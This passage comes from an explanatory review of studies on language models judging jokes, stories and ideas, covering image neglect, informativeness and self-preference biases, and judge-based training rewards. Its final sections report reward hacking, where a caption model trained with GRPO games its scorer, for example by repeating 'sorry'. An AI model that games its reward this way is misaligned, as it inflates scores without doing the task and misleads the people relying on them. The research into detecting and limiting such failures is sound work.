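Almost every judge reacted strongly to an unrelated question, with results of about 0.92 to 1.0. The exceptions were two small models built for judging, at 0.869 and 0.890. Results varied much more for unrelated images. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.959 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.955, but GPT-5.1 reached only 0.296, which is what a judge would get by lowering every 9 to about 6.6.

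All five OpenAI models, including the reasoning model o3, scored below 0.34 on this test, while every Claude model scored above 0.80. A generally capable model therefore won't necessarily check the picture when it acts as a judge. Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher without extended reasoning (0.973) than with it.

Some judges noticed that an image didn't match the question but graded the answer anyway. One question asked for a sum based on figures in a financial report, and the researchers replaced the report with a picture of elephants. The judge recognized that the picture was unrelated, but decided that this didn't matter and graded the answer on its internal consistency. Without the report, it couldn't check whether the answer's figures were invented.

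A judge might have given these scores only because it had to give some number. Lee and colleagues checked this by letting three judges answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini did so in 17% of cases, Qwen3-VL-8B in 26% and LLaVA-Critic-7B in 6.5%. Leaving those cases out hardly changed the overall results. Declining to score an answer with the wrong picture is sensible, though, so counting these refusals as successes would make the judges look somewhat better.

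### How much of this applies to jokes?

*MM-JudgeBias* includes examples with charts, tables, web pages, medical images, mathematics and code, but has no category for humor. A chart either supports an answer about it or doesn't, but a cartoon caption usually refers to its picture indirectly and may still be amusing with the wrong picture. Even people don't give every mismatched joke the lowest possible score.

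A model can do well on factual questions and still misjudge jokes, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the tests by Lee and colleagues. On factual questions, it had a BD of 1.0 for unrelated questions and 0.904 for unrelated images. As an Oogiri judge, it took off no points for an unrelated text topic and only 0.151 for an unrelated image.

The criteria explain part of this contrast. Lee and colleagues asked how well an answer followed its instructions, while the Oogiri judges rated funniness and relevance separately. But Gemini also gave the mismatched jokes high relevance scores on both kinds of topic, so the criteria can't explain all of it.

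Failing the factual test is more informative than passing it. If a judge gives a good score to an answer about a financial report when the image shows elephants, it can't be trusted to check whether a caption fits its cartoon. Passing shows that the judge can use a picture, but it still needs testing with mismatched captions.

### The more informative answer

Judges can also neglect a picture because they rely more on something in the answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that choose the better of two answers to a question about an image. Removing the image barely affected how often the judges agreed with human choices. GPT-4o's accuracy on one test fell from 66.5% to 65.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 66.9% to 64.9%. On a second, harder test, no model lost more than about 4 points.

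The researchers attribute this to informativeness bias, a tendency to choose the answer with more explanation, facts or context even when it is wrong. One question was about the name of a park, which the image didn't show. The correct answer was that the name wasn't visible, while the other answer gave an invented name and described it as carved on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model correctly answered that the name wasn't visible when asked directly.

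To measure the bias, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. They then compared the judges' accuracy in two situations:

informativeness bias = accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer − accuracy when people preferred the less informative one.

GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when the more informative answer was better, but only 26.3% of the time when the less informative answer was better. Guessing would give 50% in both cases, so GPT-4o systematically chose the wrong answer in the second. The overall accuracy of 66.5% does not show this because only 32% of the pairs were of the second kind. With equal numbers of each, accuracy would have been about 56%.

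GPT-4o's figure may be somewhat inflated because the same model judged which answers were informative. But three other models that Zou and colleagues examined closely also had large biases, from 32 to 61 points. Length explained only part of the effect, since GPT-4o's bias was still 44.6 points when the two answers were about equally long.

Giving the judge a written description along with the image made little difference. GPT-4o's accuracy went from 66.5% to 65.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 67.6% to 68.0%. A model that tends to ignore the picture may ignore a description too. A description can also leave out the detail needed to catch a mistake.

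The researchers had more success with a method called BIRCH. The judge first corrects both answers using the image, then merges the corrections into one reference answer and compares the original answers with that reference. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 75.8%. When the less informative answer was the better one, accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, still slightly worse than guessing. In a timing test with another model, judging took about twice as long with BIRCH.

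BIRCH would be hard to apply to cartoon captions because a joke has no factually correct version. The bias could still affect how captions are judged, since explaining a joke adds information and usually ruins it. One *New Yorker* cartoon shows people with enormous coffee mugs, and the winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" A researcher could pair it with a longer version that explains how much milk such a mug would need. Most people would presumably choose the original, but a judge that rewards informativeness might pick the longer one.

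## Do the same biases appear when models rate stories and ideas?

Some of the same biases appear when models rate stories and ideas, but not in every model. Several models gave novelty much more weight than usefulness, and one gave almost every story top marks for creativity. Context neglect is harder to assess, because no published study seems to have asked a model to rate a story or an idea paired with the wrong prompt, as Sakabe and colleagues did with jokes.

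### What six models count as creative

In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models from 2025, most of them small and inexpensive, how much 26 features matter to whether a product is creative. These features, which the researchers call standards, come from earlier research on how people judge creativity and include rarity, surprise, ease of use, joy and a well-known brand. Each model answered every question 100 times on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers counted a standard as important if the 95% confidence interval around its average rating was entirely above 4, the midpoint.

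Lyu and colleagues report that the models as a group kept 17 of the 26 standards. The seven highest-rated standards all concerned novelty. The eight novelty standards averaged 6.07, compared with 5.22 for enjoyment and artistry, 4.13 for usefulness and 2.83 for social and market context. Of the five standards for social and market context, the models kept only credibility, while brand, mass-market appeal, fashion and social approval fell below the midpoint.

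The figure of 17 counts the standards with an average above 4, but the stated rule requires the entire interval to be above 4, and only 11 standards meet it. Applying that rule removes credibility, which leaves no contextual standards. It also removes surprise, which matters a good deal for jokes. The models' ratings varied more for surprise than for most kinds of novelty, with averages from 3.33 for DeepSeek V3 to 5.80 for Grok 4 Fast.

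Lyu and colleagues conclude that models use a narrower set of standards than people do, but their method almost guaranteed that result. Their list of standards came from research on people, so it would leave out any standard that only models use, and a model could only match the list or fall short of it.

The models also differed from one another. A statistical method for grouping similar answers sorted the responses into six clusters, each containing a single model. The researchers had turned the models' randomness down, and each model gave nearly the same answers all 100 times, so even small differences between models would produce such clean clusters. Some differences were large, though. GPT-4.1 mini and Grok 4 Fast rated functionality at 5.67, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated it at 3.67, below the midpoint.

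### Do broader standards lead to better ratings?

In a second study, Lyu and colleagues had 293 people write 1,103 ideas for solving two workplace problems and for saving water. Three trained raters and the six models scored each idea's creativity from 1 to 7. The models' combined ratings correlated at 0.50 with the human average.

Correcting for noise in the human average, which had a reliability of 0.71, raises the correlation from 0.50 to about 0.59. The Oogiri judges reached only 0.17 to 0.27 on funniness, but their task was harder because they rated one reply at a time, while these models saw ideas in batches of 25 and the researchers averaged five ratings from each model. Pooling the three tasks could also have raised or lowered the correlation if the ideas for one task were generally better than those for another.

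Models that endorsed more of the 26 standards agreed with people more closely.

| Model | Standards rated important | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 20 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14 | 0.46 |
| ERNIE 3.5-8K | 14 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 0.41 |

A pattern across six models can't show that broad standards cause better ratings. GPT-4.1 mini may be a better judge for some other reason.

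Lyu and colleagues attribute part of the remaining disagreement to the models' low regard for social and market context. That seems unlikely here, since an idea a volunteer has just written down presumably has no brand or reputation. How much the models value usefulness is a more plausible explanation. A plan for saving water has to work, and the two models that agreed best with people were also the only two that rated both functionality and ease of use above the midpoint.

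Models seem to favor rarity in engineering ideas too. In *How do Humans and Language Models Reason About Creativity?*, Laverghetta, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked two small models and 72 people with science or engineering degrees to rate undergraduates' solutions to design problems. Each rater scored a solution's originality, then how uncommon, remote from everyday ideas and clever it was. GPT-4o mini's originality scores followed uncommonness and remoteness much more closely than cleverness. People gave cleverness more weight, especially after seeing scored examples.

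The models were nevertheless good at predicting originality. Without examples, their scores correlated with those of an earlier expert panel at 0.60 and 0.67, compared with 0.44 for the 72 people. With examples, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.76 for the models and 0.47 for the people. Examples also made the models' scores for different qualities almost interchangeable, with some correlations between them reaching 0.99. A judge can therefore predict an overall score well even when its scores for individual qualities provide very little information about those qualities.

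### Brand prestige and a joke's topic

Lyu and colleagues' third study tested whether social and market context changes a rating. It used descriptions of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that were not yet on sale. Some of the 1,195 participants read only what a product did. Others read the same description with one extra sentence about its brand, mass-market appeal, fashionability, social approval or credibility. Participants rated the product's creativity from 1 to 7, and the six models rated every version.

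The extra sentence raised people's ratings by 0.18 points on average and the models' by 0.01. No single model's ratings changed by more than 0.05, which could be due to chance. Fashionability had the largest effect on people's ratings (0.33), followed by brand (0.29) and mass-market appeal (0.16). The study found no difference between people and models for social approval and credibility.

The effect on ordinary readers may be smaller, because Lyu and colleagues excluded 305 of their 1,500 recruits for failing an attention check. To pass, anyone who had received an extra sentence had to identify it afterwards. This rule, which the researchers set in advance, removed people who had skimmed past the sentence and could hardly have been influenced by it.

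There is a better case for ignoring a product's brand than for ignoring a joke's topic. A lamp doesn't become more inventive because a famous company makes it, so a judge that ignores the brand may be fairer than a person. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues suggest that models could help screen research proposals because they may give less weight to the applicant's status. A company choosing which product to sell has more reason to care about fashion and market appeal.

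Of the 26 standards, those for usefulness come closest to covering fit, since they include whether an idea serves its purpose. The Kickstarter study didn't vary how well ideas served their purpose. A test more like the Unrelated replies in Oogiri would present a water-saving idea as the answer to one of the workplace problems.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that models give so much weight to novelty because of the text they learn from. People who write about creativity use words like "original" and "breakthrough", but they rarely say that something is creative because of its brand, even when the brand has influenced them. A model trained on their writing would learn only the reasons people state. This is plausible, but the studies didn't test it.

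The researchers also caution that a model may not apply the standards it reports. In their results, GPT-4.1 mini rated credibility at 5.56 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it at 3.00, yet the extra sentences changed their ratings by almost the same amount, 0.05 and 0.04. This is weak evidence, because only one in five of those sentences concerned credibility, but it suggests that asking a model about its standards is a poor substitute for testing its ratings.

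### Verdicts that change with the wording

A judge's rating of creativity can also depend on how the question is phrased. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several models on movie plots, solutions to practical problems and research papers. For the practical problems, they asked whether a solution was "conventional" and then whether it was "unconventional". About 20% of the verdicts contradicted each other. The judge favored one answer overall, but that answer is "unconventional" in the paper's main text and "conventional" in a figure caption.

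Repeating the question didn't produce stable verdicts either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet assessed 20 solutions three times each and gave the same verdict every time for only 40% of them. Three coin flips would all match 25% of the time. With just 20 solutions, the difference could be luck. More than half of the consistent verdicts were wrong.

Lu and colleagues compared a model judge's scores for the scientific contribution of research papers with conference reviewers' scores. The correlation was 0.159, and the best model they tried, GPT-4o, reached 0.234. The judges read only each paper's introduction, while reviewers would normally have had the whole paper, so a perfect match was never possible. That probably doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

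The results for movie plots were more mixed. People wrote half of the 300 plots and language models wrote the other half, and Lu and colleagues treated the human plots as creative. In a check on 100 pairs, human annotators preferred the human plot 88 times. A plot counted as creative only if the judge gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality. Only three plots passed, all written by people, so the judge was right 51% of the time.

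That poor result is largely due to the cutoff. The judge's scores averaged 2.69 for human plots and 2.02 for AI plots, with standard deviations of 0.76 and 0.55. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random human plot would outscore a random AI plot about 76% of the time. The judge graded harshly but ranked the two groups reasonably well. It may have been recognizing the style of AI writing, since every plot in the uncreative group came from a model.

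### Which qualities do models judge best?

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, compared human and model ratings of short literary texts in Persian. Many of the texts are a single sentence, such as "The sea of my heart is overflowing with the waves of your eyes." People wrote 100 of the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the other 100. Five graduate students and seven models scored each text from 1 to 3 on six qualities, including "fluency", which here means the number of distinct ideas, not how smoothly a text reads.

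The table gives the models' average rank correlation with the human scores. The last column shows the average for the two groups of texts, corrected for noise in the human scores.

| Quality | Human texts | GPT-3.5 texts | Reliability of human scores | Adjusted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.395 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.296 | 0.364 | 0.491 | 0.47 |
| Elaboration | 0.347 | 0.333 | 0.557 | 0.46 |
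| Overall creativity | 0.339 | 0.196 | 0.489 | 0.38 |
| Emotion | 0.196 | 0.089 | 0.415 | 0.22 |
| Attractiveness | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.399 | 0.12 |

The models judged originality fairly well but could barely judge attractiveness. Noisy human scores can't explain the difference, because the students' scores for the two qualities were almost equally reliable. Originality may be easier to judge because the instructions tied it to clichés and unexpected combinations of words, which a model can look for. Attractiveness depends more on whether a reader likes the result. Similarly, in Oogiri, all three judges agreed with people least on funniness.

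Counting the different words in a text, leaving out common ones such as "the", gave a correlation of 0.67 with the human scores for elaboration, or the amount of detail. That was about twice the models' average. Giving the models examples, combining their votes or having them debate didn't consistently improve their ratings on any of the six qualities.

Modarres and colleagues also found that paraphrasing the questions changed the models' scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's new scores correlated with its old ones at only 0.33 for fluency and 0.36 for elaboration, which is about as weak as the seven models' agreement with people on those qualities. DeepSeek-V3's originality scores were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.64.

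The poor results for emotion may not apply to longer writing. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which models' ratings of psychological depth in stories correlated with human ratings at 0.51 on average, and at 0.68 for empathy, their best result. The human raters agreed strongly with one another, which gave the models a clearer standard to match. In another 2024 study the survey describes, judgments by ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 showed almost no correlation with experts' judgments on tests of creativity in stories. Those models are now very old, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another.

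### Clarity and fit in stories

None of these studies measured clarity as Sakabe and colleagues defined it. The closest equivalent is fluency in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026), where a fluent story reads naturally and its ideas follow logically. In that study, 115 volunteers and one judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, used a scale of 1 to 5 to score 100 short stories by people and 100 by five recent models on 11 qualities, including fluency.

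The Llama judge gave every AI-written story a 5 for fluency, while people gave those stories an average of 3.63. GPT-4.1 similarly gave AI-written captions perfect scores for clarity. But the Llama judge also gave every AI-written story a 5 for originality, creativity and three other qualities. The next table shows how far its average scores exceeded people's across all 200 stories.

| Quality | Judge's average minus human average |
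|---|---|
| Value | +1.84 |
| Creativity | +1.74 |
| Surprise | +1.70 |
| Originality | +1.69 |
| Fluency | +1.18 |
| Usefulness | +0.73 |

The Oogiri judges inflated clarity far more than originality. The story judge was generous about nearly every quality, but less so about fluency than most. A halo effect probably didn't cause this, because the judge scored each quality in a separate request. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) names leniency on subjective qualities as one of the two main biases in scoring creative work, along with a preference for longer answers. So leniency also occurs outside humor, though the harsh verdicts on movie plots in Lu and colleagues' study show that it isn't universal. Judges have so far been especially lenient about clarity only when scoring jokes.

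Not all model judges emphasize novelty, either. The Llama judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with how detailed a story was, and not at all with its surprise scores. People's creativity scores correlated with both novelty and surprise. For the human-written stories, the judge's surprise scores were essentially uncorrelated with people's.

Tutone and colleagues came close to measuring fit by defining usefulness as whether a story is a valid response to its premise, the short prompt its author worked from. However, the printed instructions give the judge the story and the definition but not the premise, so the judge couldn't check this unless the premise appeared in the story. It still gave the human stories an average usefulness score of 3.53 and the AI stories 4.07. Those scores can't show whether a model would neglect a premise it had received.

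The best evidence on fit concerns single phrases. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 26 professional writers examined passages of fiction and marked phrases that were novel and phrases that didn't make sense in context. In one passage written by GPT-5, a character says the morning blessings "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which is unexpected but doesn't fit the passage.

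Saakyan and colleagues then asked models to find the phrases that the writers had marked. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of a model's choices that were right with the share of marked phrases it found. Given a few examples, GPT-5 scored 41.3 out of 100 for novel phrases and 13.5 for phrases that didn't fit. Random choices scored 9.6 and 2.3, so GPT-5 scored about four times as high as chance on novelty and six times as high on poor fit. The low score for poor fit therefore partly reflects a harder task.

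Another test suggests that the difference still matters in practice. When expert readers compared two passages imitating the same famous author, they tended to prefer the one in which GPT-5 had found more novel phrases for its length. The number of ill-fitting phrases GPT-5 found didn't help predict their choice.

An awkward phrase is much harder to notice than a joke about funeral directors under a topic about taxis, and missing one isn't the same as rewarding it. Researchers have found high scores for complete mismatches only in humor, where they have looked for them. Modality preference has also been found only in jokes, since the studies of stories and ideas described here gave their judges only text.

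## What goes wrong when these ratings are used to rank or train models?

A ranking based on a model judge's scores can put AI-written jokes above the best human ones, even when people clearly prefer the human jokes. If developers train a comedy model on those scores, it may learn to write jokes that the judge scores highly rather than jokes that an audience enjoys. The ranking error is easy to find in existing data, but the training problem is partly a prediction, because no published study appears to have trained a model on an LLM judge's humor scores and then had people check whether its jokes had become less fitting.

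### Ranking the eight types of reply

The table ranks the eight types of Oogiri reply by average funniness, first according to people and then according to GPT-4.1.

| Reply type | Human average | Human rank | GPT-4.1 average | GPT-4.1 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2.563 | 1 | 2.637 | 4 |
| Mid | 1.913 | 2 | 2.604 | 5 |
| Joke by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.803 | 3 | 2.947 | 1 |
| Joke by GPT-4.1 | 1.621 | 4 | 2.895 | 2 |
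| Joke by Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.504 | 5 | 2.794 | 3 |
| Low | 1.232 | 6 | 2.461 | 6 |
| Serious answer by GPT-4.1 | 0.976 | 7 | 1.404 | 8 |
| Unrelated | 0.681 | 8 | 2.411 | 7 |

Eight types make 28 pairs. GPT-4.1 puts 21 of them in the same order as people and reverses seven. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ (tau), is the number of matching pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total:

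τ = (21 − 7) / 28 = 0.5.

Six of GPT-4.1's seven errors came from comparing the top and middling human jokes with jokes from the three models. People rated both groups of human jokes above those of every model, while GPT-4.1 scored them below. Anyone who used its scores to find out whether AI had overtaken good amateur comedians would get the wrong answer.

Claude Sonnet 4 produces the same order as GPT-4.1, although its scores for AI jokes and top human jokes are much closer together. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reverses seven pairs, but different ones. It ranks the top human jokes first, almost tied with its own, and five of its errors involve either the Unrelated replies or its own jokes beating the middling human ones. The same correlation of 0.5 can therefore come from quite different mistakes.

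All three judges rank the models in the same order as people do: Gemini first, GPT-4.1 second and Claude third. A judge may thus rank models fairly well while misjudging how they compare with people. But three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a judge that guessed would be right one time in six. The judges may also share tastes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than three independent results. Some of the gaps are also tiny. Claude scored GPT-4.1's jokes only 0.015 points above its own.

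### Self-preference or a general liking for AI jokes?

Sakabe and colleagues' averages mostly show a preference for AI jokes in general. GPT-4.1 and Claude both scored Gemini's jokes above their own, and Claude scored its own lowest of the three. Sakabe and colleagues call the high scores for AI jokes self-preference, but that term normally means that a judge favors its own outputs or those of its model family.

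This doesn't rule out self-preference, because a judge could overrate its own jokes and still find another model's better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show that the obvious comparison can be misleading. They had four families of open models judge answers to general prompts, but no model judged its own. The Qwen judge seemed to favor its family by 16 percentage points, while the Yi judge seemed unbiased. Much of that difference arose because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

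The researchers then compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. The Qwen judge gave 62.0% of its support to Qwen's answers, while the other three judges gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave 49.7% of its support to Yi's answers, while the others gave them 42.1%. By this measure, all four judges favored their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

The same approach works on the Oogiri scores. The next table shows how far each judge's average score for each model's jokes was from that judge's average for all three models, which removes differences in how generous the judges are overall.

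| Judge | Jokes by GPT-4.1 | Jokes by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jokes by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.016 | +0.068 | −0.085 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.032 | +0.111 | −0.080 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.011 | +0.036 | −0.026 |

Each model gave its own jokes a better relative score than the other two judges did, but only by 0.04 to 0.06 points. With about 400 jokes per model, a difference that small could easily be chance.

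The broader preference for AI jokes is larger, at least in GPT-4.1. It scored the three models' jokes 0.16 to 0.31 points above the top-voted human ones, while people scored them 0.76 to 1.06 points below. Score compression can explain a smaller human lead, but not a reversed one. Claude scored AI jokes 0.05 to 0.12 points above the top human jokes, and only the largest of those gaps is clearly more than chance. Gemini didn't rate any model's jokes above the top human ones. Even GPT-4.1 may be responding to some other quality that AI jokes share, such as being easy to follow, rather than to AI authorship itself.

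### Do judges prefer text they can predict?

One explanation for self-preference is that a judge likes text it finds predictable, and its own writing is especially predictable to it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this on 33,000 conversations in which a person had compared answers from two chatbots. They defined a judge's bias as

bias = share of the judge's own wins that it recognizes − share of its own losses that it recognizes,

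where a person's choice determines which answer won. GPT-4 chose its own answer in 94.5% of the cases where people preferred it. When people preferred the other answer, GPT-4 agreed only 42.5% of the time. The difference gives a bias of 0.520, the highest of the eight models tested. Three models had negative scores, meaning that they tended to underrate themselves.

The researchers then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model can more easily predict each next word. Most of the judges favored answers with lower perplexity, and four of six did so more strongly than people. Once the researchers accounted for perplexity, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. But they couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, so they never tested this explanation on the judge with the largest bias.

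The bias score also has a weakness. GPT-4's answers won about 88% of these comparisons, and many of its few losses may have been close. A judge could get those wrong without favoring its own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which measures how much more often a judge favors its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model, and counts only that excess as self-preference.

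Newer evidence partly supports the predictability explanation. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave the average word fragment in an answer from their own model family about twice the probability they gave one in another family's answer. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the judges' preference for their own family shrank by 61%. They don't claim that predictability caused the preference. Their judges were older open models, and 55.4% of the verdicts changed when the answers switched places.

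Other recent results conflict on whether models favor their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, by 0.32 to 2.94 places. The size of this bias didn't track the quality of the answers. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared ten judges' scores for their own and other models' work. Before any controls, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 clearly scored their own work higher, while Grok 4.3 and one Qwen model scored theirs lower. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared with controls. Predictability may not be the only cause of self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines writing style and the data used in later training as other possible factors.

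None of these studies tested jokes, where predictability should matter differently because a predictable punchline may be weak. The Oogiri scores rule out a simple preference for predictable text, since the judges gave serious answers their lowest funniness scores. The judges might still score predictable jokes higher than other jokes. Researchers could test this by measuring each Oogiri joke's perplexity with an open model, then checking whether lower-perplexity jokes score higher among those that people found equally funny.

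### Three verdicts on the same captions

A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues shows how much a ranking can depend on the judge. They compared ten captions by Claude 3 Opus with the ten best-rated human captions for each of 91 *New Yorker* cartoons. GPT-4 Turbo preferred Claude's captions 54.4% of the time, which is effectively a tie. Six paid workers preferred them 34% of the time, and the magazine's former cartoon editor 1.6% of the time.

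The earlier test of GPT-4 Turbo as a judge used only captions written by people, so it could not show whether the model overrates AI writing. Given two groups of ten captions, GPT-4 Turbo picked the crowd's favorites 77.5% of the time, well ahead of paid workers. That result made it seem like a reasonable choice of judge, but a judge that can rank human jokes may still fail when some of the jokes come from a model.

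A bias toward models from its own maker, OpenAI, can't explain GPT-4 Turbo's judgment. Captions from GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, beat the top human ones only 44.5% of the time, less often than Claude's did. The results also depended on the judge and the question. When GPT-4o was given the pictures and asked to compare the best caption from each group, it chose Claude's 40.1% of the time.

The editor found the human captions more concise and better phrased, and complained that "AI tends to be too verbose in almost any task". In an example from Zhang and colleagues' presentation, the cartoon shows aliens at a shopping mall. A person wrote, "Oh sure, now you look at a map." GPT-4o wrote, "We travel light-years, and we still need directions!" Both jokes are about getting lost, but GPT-4o's spells out the contrast between traveling light-years and needing directions, while the human one also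 suggests a long-running argument between the travelers.

These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at writing and judging. The result is still a good reason to validate a judge on the kind of comparison it will be used to make.

### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the highly rewarded ones. For jokes, the reward can come from a judge. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several replies to the same topic and compares each reward with the group's average:

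advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To see what a biased judge could do, imagine a group of four replies that received the average Oogiri funniness scores for their types. These would be their advantages:

| Reply | People's scores | GPT-4.1's scores | Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores |
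|---|---|---|---|
| High | +1.36 | +1.15 | +1.49 |
| Mid | +0.45 | +0.80 | −0.02 |
| Low | −0.52 | −0.71 | −1.33 |
| Unrelated | −1.29 | −1.24 | −0.14 |

The advantages calculated from GPT-4.1's scores are surprisingly close to those calculated from people's. GPT-4.1's scores for the four types differ by less than a quarter of a point, but dividing by the standard deviation widens those gaps. Training on Gemini's scores would discourage weak jokes that fit the topic far more strongly than jokes that don't fit it at all.

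Real training would be much noisier because it uses the scores of individual replies. If those scores are roughly bell-shaped and independent, people would rate a random Unrelated reply above a random top-voted one about 2% of the time. GPT-4.1 would do so about 42% of the time and Gemini about 48%. Training would reward the off-topic reply in many groups, even with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

The effect of a bias also depends on which score becomes the reward. Because GPT-4.1 and Gemini rated Unrelated replies as more original than top-voted jokes, rewarding originality alone could teach a model to ignore the topic. Clarity inflation could keep a model trained on clarity from becoming clearer, because when every reply in a group gets a 4 for clarity, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from that score.

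Small errors in the ratings can grow during training because the model repeatedly adjusts to whatever earns a higher score. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

### Training on a judge's ranking

Some humor researchers already train models on judges' preferences, as the *HumorGen* project did. In *Culture-Aware Humorous Captioning*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a judge supply the reward directly when they trained a model to write funny image captions for a "Western" or "Eastern" cultural context, which in practice also meant writing in English or Chinese.

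For each image, the model wrote eight captions, and an LLM judge ranked them together with a reference caption. The model received a positive reward for each caption ranked above the reference and a negative reward for each one ranked below it. The researchers used rankings because a judge's absolute scores can be unstable.

They also added a penalty to discourage reward hacking. They collected examples of known ways that captions go wrong, converted each kind into an average numerical representation and penalized new captions that came too close:

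penalty = max(0, similarity to the bad examples − threshold).

This can catch familiar failures, but a model could still find a new one.

The table shows average scores out of 10 at each training stage. In the first stage, the model imitated Western examples, and the last stage added a small set of mostly Eastern ones.

| Stage | Western humor | Western image relevance | Eastern humor | Eastern image relevance |
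|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.41 | 7.04 | 6.63 | 7.17 |
| After imitating examples | 6.25 | 6.42 | 5.98 | 6.80 |
| After training on the judge's rankings | 6.47 | 6.86 | 5.97 | 6.84 |
| After adding the penalty | 6.65 | 6.88 | 5.97 | 6.87 |
| After the final examples | 6.67 | 6.88 | 6.68 | 6.89 |

Relevance scores fell during imitation but rose during training on the judge's rankings, so there is no evidence here that this training made the captions fit their images less well. Humor improved only in the Western setting, where the penalty contributed almost as much as the rankings.

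People scored only 20% of the test captions, and an LLM judge scored the other 80%. Suppose training lowered people's scores by half a point but raised the judge's by half a point. The combined score would still rise by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 points. The published averages combine both sources, so they can't show whether people's scores and the judge's both improved.

Xu and colleagues tested three possible judges on 400 pairs of captions. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all became less accurate when the captions were closer in quality. These harder comparisons are probably more relevant to training, because eight captions by the same model for the same image are likely to be similar. The researchers chose GPT-5.1 for the automatic scoring because it was the most accurate in both languages and at both levels of difficulty.

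### What happens when a model chases the reward?

The best direct evidence of reward hacking in humor comes from *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. Lange trained a model on *New Yorker* captions, then used GRPO to try to make it funnier. A smaller model trained on human ratings scored the output, rather than an LLM judge following written instructions.

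One version of the reward combined the scorer's rating with a measure of surprise and relevance. In simplified form, the second part was

a × log p(topic | caption) − b × log p(caption | topic),

where a and b are weights and p is a probability according to a fixed copy of the model. The first term is high when the caption makes the topic easy to guess, and the second rewards a caption that the topic makes hard to predict. Together they attempt to reward a joke for being unexpected but still related to its topic.

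At a low learning rate, training barely changed the model. It often wrote the same captions as before, and no version of the reward made them reliably funnier. At higher rates, the scorer's average rating rose from 0.846 to as much as 1.093, but the captions became useless. Some versions of the model gave the same response to all 44 test cartoons, such as "sorry" over and over, and the scorer rated these responses above normal captions.

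Adding surprise and relevance made the collapse happen sooner, at one-tenth the learning rate that caused it with the humor score alone. Lange also tried training the scorer to give empty and repetitive captions a zero. It learned to recognize the artificial examples but became much worse at ranking real captions, and strings of "sorry" still scored higher than normal captions.

The scorer also overrated the model's captions before any collapse, rating them above human captions about 60% of the time. In a separate test, 46 people ranked three captions for each of 20 cartoons. They preferred the human caption 78.9% of the time over the one from the GRPO model, and 74.9% of the time over the one from the version without GRPO. These figures overstate the contrast, because the people saw human captions from the top 10%, while the scorer's comparison used a broader sample. But people also showed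 no significant preference between the two versions of the model, so the extra training hadn't helped.

Zhang and colleagues saw a milder failure in 2024. They trained a small model, Mistral 7B, using a scorer based on human caption ratings as the reward. The reward went up, but GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's captions to typical contest entries only 24.7% of the time, down from 25.8% before training. Using the same scorer only to choose the best of several captions raised the figure to 35.7%. The researchers suggest that the scorer worked on ordinary captions but made mistakes on the unusual ones that training pushed the model toward.

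Lange's second experiment comes closest to testing whether training amplifies a bias toward novelty. The task was to make a news headline funny by changing one word. The scorer often gave high scores to random substitutions, such as changing "Florida politics" to "tree politics" in a story about Puerto Rican migration. It gave that edit 2.94 out of 3, while people gave it 0.4. Another edit had a butler bringing Donald Trump a comb instead of a Coke, which people gave 2.6 and the scorer gave 0.23.

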